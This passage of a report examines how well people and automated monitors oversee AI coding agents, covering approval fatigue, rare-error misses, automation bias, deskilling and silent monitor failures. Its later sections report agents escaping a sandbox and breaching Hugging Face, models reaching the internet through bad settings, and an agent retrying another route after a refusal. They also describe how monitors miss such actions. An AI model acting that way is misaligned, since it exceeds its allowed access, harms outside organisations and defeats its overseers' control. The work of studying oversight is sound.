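The testers refused only six of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed. If both a tester and the classifier had checked every command, together they would have stopped 943, six more than the classifier alone. If the testers' misses had been unrelated to the classifier's, the testers would have refused about 16 of the 116, so those commands were probably harder for people too.

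Testers also approved 85% of the commands that the classifier blocked. This matters because Claude Code hands the decision to the user after repeated blocks. But the testers saw an ordinary request and did not know that a classifier would have blocked it. A user who knows that Claude Code has just blocked several actions may well check the next one more carefully.

The experiment was artificial in ways that could have biased the result in either direction. Testers had none of their own code at stake, but they knew the vendor was evaluating them, though not on what. People who feel watched tend to take more care. Anthropic also has an interest in the outcome, which is a reason to wait for an independent replication. Still, these factors can't easily explain a gap of 75 percentage points across more than a thousand people.

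Someone who takes over at the start of an outage is fresh, but even early in a session, testers refused only about 17% of the dangerous commands and let through about five in six. Their refusal rate later fell to about 5%. Anthropic doesn't say how many testers each figure is based on, so the size of the decline is uncertain.

### Approvals in everyday use

Anthropic's usage data suggest that people pay more attention to some requests than to others. Users approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before it starts work. These figures show that the same people will read and object when they review whole plans and have only a few to review. They may reject a plan because they want something else, so the 39% doesn't measure how well they spot danger.

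Many users would not see the approval requests, even outside the quarter of sessions that were starting with the prompts switched off. In June 2026, 5% of active command-line users had a rule that allowed every shell command, and another 43% had one that allowed any program in a language such as Python. Auto mode suspends these broad rules, but they apply again as soon as the user switches to another mode. If these users returned to manual approval, many commands would run without being checked by a classifier or a person.

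Developers report similar habits. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 people who use coding agents how often they approved seven types of action without close review. About 64% said they often did so for at least one type. For individual types, the share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or outside services.

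Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without a close look, compared with 67% of the others, a gap that could be due to chance. Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to approve actions this way (70%) than those who knew of none (43%). This difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, although they had suspected that heavy use might explain it, with heavy users both hearing of more problems and approving more actions.

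These are volunteers' own accounts, and people may not remember how closely they checked something they only glanced at. Developers who inspected diffs (line-by-line comparisons of the old and new code) less often approved four of the riskier types of action, including destructive commands, without close review. A diff may give them something concrete to check, or careful developers may be more likely both to inspect diffs and to review risky actions closely.

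### Hidden defects in code that passes its checks

Approving a command takes a second or two, and a reviewer with more time might catch more errors. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people with at least basic programming skills six short Python programming tasks. A coding agent wrote each function, and participants could read it, run it, change it and question the agent before submitting it.

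The agent's code was correct for two of the tasks. For another two, it had a fault that made the automatic checks fail, with a comment explaining the problem. For the remaining two, the code passed the checks but broke one of the written requirements. Although the researchers had warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions, participants corrected only 28 of the 71 hidden defects (39%).

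| Task | Hidden defect | Corrected | Average confidence, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge overlapping class times | Also merges classes that run back to back | 1 of 12 | 4.08 |
| List who attended each class | Drops people who attend a second class | 3 of 12 | 4.08 |
| Report each machine's current status | Keeps the first reading instead of the latest | 4 of 12 | 4.00 |
| Put a waiting list in order | Keeps the first request listed instead of the earliest made | 5 of 11 | 4.27 |
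| Merge duplicate tags | Splits tags again if only their capital letters differ | 6 of 12 | 3.83 |
| Add up members' bills | Ignores refunds | 9 of 12 | 4.50 |

Participants were about as confident on the task where one in twelve found the defect as on tasks where a third or half did. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed a defect, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5. Their confidence was therefore almost useless for judging whether they had found the defect. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were somewhat more useful, but mainly when compared with the same person's ratings on other tasks.

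Most of the misses happened even though participants had checked the agent's work. In 65 of the 71 cases, they went beyond the required checks. In 23 cases, they made only general extra checks, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to review its own code. In 40 cases, they examined a risk that the requirements raised, and in 35 of those they produced a result that exposed the defect. Five times, they did not realise what that result meant when it was on the screen.

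The billing task shows why a general check is not enough. The agent's code ignored refunds as if they were cancelled charges. A test with cancelled charges would have passed, but a participant who tested a charge followed by an equal refund would have seen the error at once, because the total should have been zero.

Dissanayake and colleagues also found that participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time went on the repair, so the gap overstates how much longer they spent looking for the defect.

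The 39% is probably too optimistic for most oversight work in one respect, because two thirds of the tasks began with faulty code. Participants had good reason to expect errors, especially after learning their first three results, whereas someone who approves an agent's actions may not see a harmful one for days.

### Why people miss rare items

Psychologists have studied this problem mostly with pictures. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people look for target objects in images somewhat like airport X-rays. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did.

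Fleck and Mitroff, in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), repeated the experiment with twenty young adults, who looked for a tool among photographs of toys, clothes, birds and food. This time, ten of the twenty could press a key during the next image to reverse their last answer.

The results for the first ten help to separate two explanations. Perhaps people become worse at telling a tool from a toy, or perhaps they see as well as before but want more evidence before they report a tool. Signal detection theory, a standard way to analyse such decisions, has a measure for each:

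sensitivity *d′* = *z*(catch rate) − *z*(false alarm rate)

criterion *c* = −½ [*z*(catch rate) + *z*(false alarm rate)]

Here *z* turns a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. A higher *d′* means people tell good items from bad ones more accurately, and a higher *c* means they need more evidence before raising an alarm. The last two columns of the table apply the formulas to the average rates Fleck and Mitroff report.

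| Images with a tool | Tools missed | False alarms | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 0.70% | 3.7 | 0.6 |
| 10% | 19% | 0.22% | 3.7 | 1.0 |
| 2% | 31% | 0.06% | 3.7 | 1.4 |

People could distinguish tools equally well throughout but became much more reluctant to report one. The last false alarm rate comes from only about six responses, so the close match is partly luck. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found the same pattern, with a large shift towards answering "absent" and no reliable change in sensitivity. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, so the published average may be too high.

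This reluctance makes sense when a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, because a doubtful item is more likely to be harmless if nearly all items are. It's a poor policy for a reviewer of destructive commands, because a miss can do far more harm than a few minutes' delay.

The participants who could correct themselves missed only 4%, 10% and 10% of the tools. Before their corrections, their miss rates were close to the other group's. Fleck and Mitroff concluded that people had often noticed the rare tool but had already pressed the wrong key out of habit. A user who approves a deletion a moment too soon cannot undo it once the command has run.

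Inattention is another explanation besides habit. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, studied 60 people and attributed most of the misses to lapses of attention. Being able to correct the last answer would do little for someone who wasn't paying attention when they gave it.

Researchers have also disagreed about whether the low-prevalence effect occurs in professionals. Fleck and Mitroff thought radiologists might escape it because they spend 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray and read fewer than 100 a day. Fleck and Mitroff also cited a study that found no significant effect in that setting. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reports that later studies found the effect in trained radiologists and airport screeners. Caruso and colleagues found no sign in their pooled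 data that experts were less prone to it than novices.

Most of these experiments used targets that appeared in at least 2% of images, much more often than the one harmful action in a thousand in the earlier examples. A mobile game about airport security provides data on rarer targets. Players looked for 78 forbidden items and spotted 92% of those that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. The underlying study, *The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014), found that detection fell by about the same amount with each tenfold drop in frequency.

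Unlike these pictures, a permission request shows one command, so there is nothing to search for. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments closer to that situation, in which people sorted single items into two classes. When one class became rare and nobody told people whether they were right, they put more items into it. Users who behaved this way would refuse more harmless commands as dangerous ones became rarer. Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands as their sessions went on, which suggests habit or tiredness, but the company's figures don't include how often they refused harmless ones.

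### Wrong suggestions from a machine

When an automated reviewer gives a wrong verdict instead of crashing, automation bias can make people judge worse than they would without its advice. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues tested this on 27 radiologists in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023). The radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked on a standard scale, and with each one they saw a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

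*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, gives the results by experience.

| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly with a correct suggestion | Rated correctly with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups did almost equally well when the suggestions were correct, so a hospital that looked only at those cases could easily conclude that experience no longer mattered. The very experienced group was right more than twice as often as the inexperienced group when the suggestions were wrong, but it still erred in more than half of those cases. The researchers made up the suggestions, and nearly a third of the last 40 were wrong. People might trust a real product more if it erred less often, which could make its rare errors even harder to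 catch.

A medical AI that wrongly gives the all-clear is the closest medical parallel to an automated reviewer that lets a harmful action through. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that, in a later experiment, radiologists' median catch rate for cancers fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly raised no alert. The radiologists also looked at those images less, so they gathered less evidence of their own as well as deferring to the AI.

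Experts can sometimes resist false alarms. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine doctors read brain scans with and without AI. When the AI marked an aneurysm (a bulge in a blood vessel) that wasn't there, inexperienced readers rated the scan as unremarkable in 7 of 30 readings, down from 19 without the AI. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings with or without it. The study was small and tested a different task from the mammography experiments, so it can't show whether false alarms are generally easier to resist than false all-clears.

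### What helps people catch more

In *Looks Fine to Me*, participants corrected 28% of the hidden defects in the first round of a single session and 51% in the second, after seeing their results. They checked no more often in the second round, but more of their checks addressed something that could go wrong, and they were better at recognising a bad result. Some of the gain may have come from practice with the tools.

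Skill also helped. Participants who called themselves beginners corrected 17% of the defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, though only six participants were beginners and seven were advanced. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference, so someone who has used a coding agent every day for a year is not necessarily a good choice to check one's work.

Participants also seemed to pay closer attention after a visible failure, but not for long. They caught 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a task with failed checks, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues treat it as suggestive.

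Many attempts to help people find rare items in pictures have failed. Becker and colleagues list several, including forcing people to wait before they answer and showing them which parts of the image they have not yet looked at. Evidence on having two people check each image is mixed. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, of seven methods Wolfe's group tested, only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and they also raised false alarms.

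Becker and colleagues compared such bursts with extra targets scattered through the work. They asked 102 students to look for a letter T among Ls, with a T in one image in ten. About half of the students also got a burst of 50 extra images, half of them with a T. The others got 50 extra images that all contained a T, mixed in among the real ones. After each extra image, the students learned whether there had been a T and where. Both methods helped students catch more of the real targets, with no significant difference between the two and no noticeable rise in false alarms. Students also took about a quarter of a second longer before deciding that an image contained no T. Scattered targets may be more practical, because they interrupt real work only briefly and can show when someone's performance dips.

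In further experiments with scattered targets, the benefit depended on how closely the extra targets resembled the real ones. It came from making targets seem more common rather than from the feedback alone. This fits the finding by Caruso and colleagues that accurate feedback on every item makes the problem worse. When targets are rare, such feedback mostly confirms that there was nothing to find. If resemblance matters in AI oversight too, practice with commands that delete a whole disk would do little to help people notice an agent that has misread what its user agreed to.

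Motivation may matter too. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that rewards weakened the rare-target effect, and *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports the same for intrinsic motivation and false feedback. False feedback can mean telling people they missed targets that were never there. An employer could hardly keep doing this without losing its staff's trust.

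At these catch rates, a small team covering an outage would stop only some of the harmful actions it reviews. In the earlier example, five people judged 360 of the day's 10,000 actions, and a good ranking put eight of the ten harmful ones in front of them. They would stop about one of the eight at the rate of Anthropic's testers, three at the average rate in *Looks Fine to Me*, and four or five at the rate of that paper's advanced programmers. The ranking might also raise the catch rate, because it makes harmful actions about 22 times as common among the actions people see.

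## Do reviewers lose their skill while a machine does the checking?

Most of the catch rates above come from single sessions, but a fallback team may go months between outages, doing little of the work it would have to take over. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) argued that people in this position are least prepared when they are most needed. The paper is mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits.

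Lisanne Bainbridge observed in "Ironies of Automation" that engineers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to an operator, who watches the system and takes over when something goes wrong. The operator therefore gets little practice at the routine work. Unused skills weaken, and so does knowledge, because people recall best what they use often. The operator also understands less about what the plant is doing, since people build that understanding by making decisions about it. When the operator has to take over, something unusual has probably happened, and the job demands more skill than usual.

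If a machine does part of the work, people practise that part less. The cases they take over may be harder than average, depending on the system. An automated reviewer that escalates the cases it can't resolve sends people hard ones, but it does so every day, which keeps them in practice. If the automated reviewer crashes, people have to review all the cases, most of which are routine.

Bainbridge's testable claims are that people's skills fade fast enough to matter and that people lose track of a process they only supervise. She offered little direct evidence that skills fade. She cited studies in which experienced operators controlled a plant more smoothly than inexperienced ones, but that doesn't show that experienced operators get worse when they stop controlling it.

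She also worried that the next generation of supervisors in automated plants would lack the experience of the first, who had learned the job by doing it. Someone may therefore fail at a takeover because they have lost a skill, never acquired it, or have it but don't know what is going on. Practice may restore a lost skill, but someone who never had it needs to learn the work from the start, and someone who has lost track of the situation needs time and information.

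### Colonoscopies in Poland and Norway

Some of the most direct evidence on lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Some doctors now use AI that marks suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied how doctors who regularly used such AI performed without it.

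The study compared unassisted colonoscopies at four Polish centres in the three months before the centres introduced AI and the three months after. The 19 doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 procedures before (28.4%) and 145 of 648 after (22.4%). Many patients have no adenoma, so these percentages understate how often the doctors identified patients who had one. If adenomas were equally common in both periods, the share of patients with adenomas whom the doctors identified fell by about a fifth. Each doctor had already performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, according to The Hospitalist, so inexperience can't explain the drop.

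However, the procedures were not assigned at random. *Augmentation or erosion?* lists the season, a trend over time and a change in the patients as other possible explanations. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also warned against blaming AI alone. HMP Global Learning Network reports that patients aged 60 or over had 3.6 times the odds of a detected adenoma, so a change in the patients could greatly affect the results. After the researchers adjusted for age, sex and other factors, the odds of detection in unassisted procedures were still 31% lower once AI was in use. But they could adjust only for what they had measured. If doctors tended to use AI on patients they thought likely to have growths, the unassisted group would have contained fewer growths to find.

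The size of the drop is also uncertain. The published range is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, which matches a calculation treating all 1,443 procedures as independent. Only 19 doctors performed them, so the true range may be wider. The drop was larger in centres that had started with higher rates. This surprised the researchers, but chance alone tends to produce this pattern, because a centre that has an unusually good three months will usually do less well in the next three.

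A later Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). The researchers followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted the procedures in which the doctor found a polyp (a growth of any kind) of at least 5 millimetres.

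| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced (adenomas) | 28.4% | Not part of the comparison | 22.4%, while using AI on other patients |
| Norway, 6 experienced (larger polyps) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2%, after AI was gone |
| Norway, 7 inexperienced (larger polyps) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3%, after AI was gone |

The inexperienced doctors seem to have kept some of their improvement, but three of the seven did only 14, 17 and 25 procedures in the last phase, and those three had started with the lowest rates. The gain almost disappeared once the researchers accounted for who had performed each procedure. These doctors were also still learning, so improvement from experience could have hidden a loss caused by AI.

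For the experienced doctors, the margin of error just excludes a lasting loss as large as the Polish one, but a smaller loss, from 28.3% to about 23%, would still fit the data. AI had not improved these doctors' detection, so perhaps they never relied on it much. Pedersen and colleagues also describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI did not decline, although growing experience could have hidden a loss there too.

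The trial tested doctors after AI was removed, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other patients, so the trial does not repeat the Polish study. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both results could be right if the loss of skill fades once doctors stop using AI. They cite a study in which doctors' eyes moved less across the screen when AI was on. A habit of looking less could carry over to unassisted work and disappear within weeks.

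Even a temporary loss of skill matters for a fallback team, because if reviewers need several weeks to recover their old habits, they will work below their best throughout a two-day outage. The Polish doctors, who switched between assisted and unassisted work, are more like reviewers on the first day of an outage than the Norwegian doctors are.

### Airline pilots without their automation

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) found in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* that some skills hold up better than others. They had 16 airline pilots fly routine and unusual scenarios in a Boeing 747-400 simulator with varying amounts of automation. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, they recorded how often the pilots made significant errors in speed, altitude or course.

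*Use It or Lose It* (Werfelman, 2015) reports that the pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft reasonably well. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display. This supports Bainbridge's argument about knowledge and diagnosis, but goes against another part of it, because she expected physical skills to deteriorate too, especially fine control and timing. Judging an agent's commands is mental work, so the physical skills the pilots kept offer little reassurance about reviewers.

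The experiment compared pilots' performance under different amounts of automation. It shows what they found hard with less help, but it can't measure how much skill they had lost because it tested them at only one point in their careers. Casner and colleagues thought that pilots' thinking skills might depend on how actively they supervised the automation. If so, two pilots with the same number of hours on autopilot could differ considerably in how well they take over.

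### Programmers who learn with AI help

People can also fail to acquire a skill. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes for two tasks using Trio, a library of ready-made Python code that none of them had used before. A randomly chosen half could ask an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

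The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on average, which is 15% of the quiz's 27 points, although the paper reports 17%. The gap was largest on questions about finding faults in code, which is much of what a reviewer does. The programmers without AI ran into a median of three errors during the tasks, compared with one in the AI group, and had to solve them alone. Shen and Tamkin think the group without AI learned more by working through these errors.

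People with AI weren't significantly faster on average, but all 26 of them finished the second task, while four of the 26 without it ran out of time. The researchers watched recordings of the sessions and sorted most of the AI group by how they had used the assistant.

| How they used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
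| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

The people who asked for explanations scored far better than those who only wanted the work done. But they chose their own methods, so they may have been more curious or more able to begin with. The groups also had only two to seven people each, which is too small to rank them firmly.

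Anthropic, where the research took place, describes the participants as mostly junior, but more than half had been programming for at least seven years. The AI group scored lower at every level of experience, so long experience doesn't guarantee that someone will learn a new system while AI does the work.

The experiment lasted about an hour and used a chat assistant. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to leave people with even less understanding, because agents require less involvement, and *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) reports that coding agents raise productivity but harm understanding. In interviews for *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026), most participants said that learning with AI tends to be shallower. Programmers surveyed for *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience Between Developing Software* (2026) read documentation less often when they used AI. These accounts fit the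 experiment, although people who read less documentation do not necessarily know less.

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) cautions that the evidence does not show AI eroding learning at scale. Employers' data mostly record how people use skills they already have. A company could therefore see its output rise for years while its new staff learned too little to review it on their own.

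AI can also help people learn. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI did better in later colonoscopies than doctors who had trained without it. The study covered only six doctors, but a tool that points to a growth the trainee has overlooked does give immediate feedback, whereas a tool that writes a trainee's code takes away the practice.

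### Losing track of the current situation

A skilled person can still make a poor decision if they don't know what has happened so far. Bainbridge noted that operators who ran a plant by hand came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. Someone who has to take over suddenly doesn't have that time and must decide with very little information.

If a reviewer needs 20 minutes to catch up, that is a small part of a two-day outage but half of a 40-minute one. Catching up also takes more work for people who review agents. A plant operator catches up once, on one plant, while a person who receives escalations from 30 agents has to find out what each was asked to do and what it has already done.

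A short record of the user's request, the agent's earlier actions and anything left half-finished would help reviewers more than extra training, which would not solve this problem. Even an expert programmer asked to approve the deletion of a branch needs to know whether a colleague is using it. The record would have to come from the logs, because the agent's own account may be wrong.

Automation doesn't always leave people less aware. Bainbridge cites an experiment in which pilots on autopilot planned less deeply when conditions outside the aircraft were abnormal, but more deeply when the aircraft itself had an emergency. In the emergency, the autopilot probably freed them to think. An automated reviewer could also free human reviewers to think, if they used the time to follow what the agents were doing.

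### Does overseeing AI agents degrade the overseer?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent produces plans, reasoning and commands faster than its user can read them, and the user wants to get their own work done, so they begin to approve requests out of habit. Mitchell and colleagues argue that, over time, users lose the attention, judgement and knowledge of the task that good oversight requires.

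They add that the damage could feed back into the models. If developers train on approvals as a sign of success, a tired user who accepts a confident, easily skimmed plan rewards the model for producing more like it. Later users then have even less reason to look closely.

The paper makes an argument but reports no experiment of its own, and some steps in the argument are better supported than others. Anthropic's test with paid testers, described earlier, is good evidence that people approve dangerous commands without noticing. The evidence for a lasting loss of ability is weaker, because the colonoscopy and programming studies tested people whom AI had helped with a task, not people who judged an agent's actions. Someone who judges an agent's actions all day gets plenty of practice at judging, though little at programming.

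The argument therefore depends on whether people need to keep doing a task to judge it well. In the earlier experiment with hidden defects, advanced programmers caught more than beginners, which suggests that knowledge of the task matters. People used to AI agents did no worse than others, though they might have if using agents seriously damaged people's skill. But the experiment was so small that it could easily have missed a moderate effect.

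Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections, including that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent asks for permission to act in the middle of a long plan. They also cite users' own reports of fading attention and a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with AI. Neither the reports nor the study measures how well anyone reviews an agent, and the Norwegian trial partly supports the objection, at least for doctors.

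They argue that better explanations and logs help but do not solve the problem. Tired users still need rest, which no screen design can provide. Users also seldom read explanations closely, and a wrong explanation can make them trust a wrong action.

Mitchell and colleagues dispute the expectation that well-aligned AI will make human oversight unnecessary. They argue that nobody has demonstrated such systems, and that training on human preferences can't produce them if the people giving feedback have stopped paying attention. They acknowledge that this second argument is weaker now that developers increasingly train models on feedback from other models. The same trend also weakens the feedback loop they describe, because human approvals then have less influence on the model.

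### Which remedies have evidence behind them?

Mitchell and colleagues want people to do the underlying task regularly without AI. Bainbridge similarly suggested that operators run the plant by hand for a short time in every shift. The Polish result, if AI did cause it, casts doubt on both proposals. Those doctors still performed an average of 34 unassisted colonoscopies each in the three months after AI arrived, but their detection rate fell.

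They may have lacked feedback, since a doctor who overlooks a growth usually doesn't find out at the time. Bainbridge held that people develop working knowledge only by using it and seeing the results. Reviewers may therefore benefit more from practicing on cases with known answers, such as past incidents.

Unassisted practice also needs to be enforced. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the people told to work without AI used it anyway, and about 25% did in the second, after a stricter warning. These were paid online workers with an interest in finishing quickly, but employees with deadlines also have that interest.

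Bainbridge recommended simulators where hands-on practice is impractical. A simple one can teach how a system normally behaves, but people need a realistic one to learn fast reactions. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so she wanted operators to practise general strategies for working out what is wrong. She thought operators of the most reliable systems might need the most training because they rarely intervene.

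Another remedy, rotation, can mean giving people a rest or moving them between assisted and unassisted work. The case for rest is strong. Bainbridge cites experiments showing that even highly motivated people can't pay effective attention to a display where little happens for more than about half an hour. But rest doesn't restore a skill that has faded over months, and the Polish study raises doubts about whether alternating between the two kinds of work protects it.

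Rotation can also make it harder for reviewers to keep track of the work they are checking. If reviewers rotate every 30 minutes and each needs 15 minutes to catch up, half of the working time goes to catching up. The next reviewer could start reading before the previous one leaves, but then the employer has to pay two people for part of each shift.

Mitchell and colleagues also propose deliberate friction, such as having reviewers record their own judgement before they see the machine's, or asking them what evidence would change their mind. They cite research in which such steps reduced overreliance on AI, though users tended to dislike them. This is evidence that the steps improve decisions at the time, but it doesn't show that they help people keep their skills for longer.

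Extra steps seem to help only if they make people think. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, participants who typed out the assistant's code by hand took longer than those who pasted it but scored no better on the quiz. Extra steps also reduce how many items a team can review. The team of five in the earlier example judges 360 items a day at five minutes each. One more minute per item would cut this to 300, the number that arrive each day, and leave no time to clear a backlog. It therefore makes sense to reserve extra steps for actions that people can't undo.

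Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors in an agent's output. Reviewers who miss them would get a break, a different task or more training. Planted targets helped people find rare letters in the experiments described earlier, but Bainbridge warned against making a computer fail more often on purpose, because operators would stop trusting it. An employer could probably avoid most of this loss of trust by telling reviewers in advance that some errors will be planted, and revealing each one as soon as they have answered, so that nobody mistakes a planted error for a real one.

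## What happens when the automated reviewer keeps running but misses things?

A well-trained fallback team can help only if someone calls on it. When the flight plan software at NATS stopped, engineers got an alarm at once and staff began entering plans by hand. In a silent failure, the automated reviewer keeps running but lets some harmful items through, so no alarm sounds and nobody takes over. People go on judging the cases it escalates and don't see the ones it misses.

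A silent failure can therefore do more damage than a complete outage. In the invented workload of 10,000 actions a day, ten are harmful. If the reviewer stopped for two days and everything went through unchecked, 20 harmful actions would take effect. Suppose instead that it kept running but no longer recognised a kind of action that accounts for three of the ten. It would let through another 20 in about a week, and 270 if nobody noticed for three months. In general,

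extra misses = harmful items per day × drop in catch rate × days until someone notices.

An outage cuts the catch rate to zero, but people usually notice it within minutes or hours, while a silent failure may lower the rate only slightly but can last for months.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company's monitors read its models' reasoning during many training runs and most internal coding work, but not during these tests. OpenAI had also left out the automated reviewers and some other safeguards that its customers get, because it wanted to measure what the models could do.

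Other checks did detect something. OpenAI had cut many of its research agents off from the internet and from each other, but some of them got online on 26 May. An OpenAI team saw signs of this in late May. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert about unusual activity in the research network, and staff traced it to the hacking tests. The on-call staff advised that the tests did not need to stop, according to OpenAI's technical report.

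On 5 July, staff took an internal service offline after the agents had overloaded it, and later rebuilt it. The people leading the response did not yet know how much the agents were communicating with each other. The tests resumed on 7 July, agents were online again the next day, and the break-in happened between 11 and 13 July.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking about its own data. On 19 July, OpenAI received an alert about unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems, and on 20 July it discovered its agents' role. If the agents had left those systems alone, OpenAI might have learned of their role from Hugging Face, whose investigation had already found the name of an OpenAI server.

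According to The Indian Express, METR, an organisation that studies the risks of AI systems, lists several ways a monitor that checks each action can fail: an action may fall outside the monitor's criteria, never reach the monitor, escape detection, or be wrongly cleared by a human reviewer. At least two of these problems contributed to the break-in. The tests never reached the monitors that check reasoning, and when the security tool raised an alert, people let the tests continue. Wider coverage would fix only the first of these two failures.

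OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity through its expanded monitoring system. The system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. This suggests that monitoring could have prevented the break-in, but the test was favourable because OpenAI had already used what it learned from the incident to make its monitors better at detecting this kind of behaviour. The replay also can't show whether the security team would have stopped the tests after receiving the alert.

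### Wrong settings and a changing mix of cases

Wrong settings can also cause a silent failure, because software applying a faulty rule still runs and reports no error. Business Standard's *OpenAI alerts more than 100 organisations over rogue AI agent activity* (2026) quotes OpenAI admitting that some models "did not have the ideal restrictions applied". The news agency Anadolu reported in July 2026 that models at Anthropic had breached three real organisations during misconfigured security tests dating back to April.

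A working monitor can limit the damage from a wrong setting. In September, a model in training at OpenAI reached the live internet through an error in the settings for DNS, the system that translates internet names into addresses. Business Today reports that the monitor flagged this within 15 minutes and that a person began to investigate three minutes later. This incident is better evidence than a replay, because nobody knew the outcome in advance. But one catch is little evidence of how often the monitor misses things, since it may have missed other incidents in September that nobody has discovered yet.

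Sometimes the settings are right but the rule is too vague. An OpenAI agent gathering public data on medical spending got into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. When refused, the agent tried another route. Chetan Arora, who teaches cybersecurity at Monash University, told The Indian Express that a monitor should treat this pattern as a warning sign. But harmless agents do this too. For example, a blocked agent in Claude Code or Codex may look for a safer route. A monitor that flagged every new attempt would raise many false alarms unless it could also judge whether the new route was allowed.

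The share of harmful actions a reviewer catches can also fall because the work changes, even if the reviewer doesn't. Suppose it catches 95% of blatant attacks but only half of the cases where an agent oversteps a vague instruction. It catches about 91% of harmful actions when nine in ten are blatant attacks and the rest are oversteps, but only about 73% when the two are equally common.

Staff would hardly notice this from the alarm count. With 40 false alarms a day, the total would fall from about 49 to 47, but chance alone typically moves a count of that size by about seven. Even staff who knew the normal average exactly would need roughly two months of daily counts to be fairly sure anything had changed.

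Agents' work is changing quickly. Srikumar and Nguyen report that the share of agents' tools that take direct action, such as editing files, running code or making payments, rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. A reviewer's catch rate measured at the start of that period may be a poor estimate of its catch rate at the end.

Arora also warns about harm that a monitor of single actions can't detect, such as slow, persistent attempts, coordination among many agents, and access that widens a little at a time. He cites the Hugging Face break-in, which involved roughly 700 agents, and says that none of them looked suspicious individually. But in OpenAI's preliminary tests, its automated reviewer for Codex would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each of the recorded runs it examined. Arora's concern is reasonable in general, but in this case a review of single actions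 would probably have detected the break-in if OpenAI had used one.

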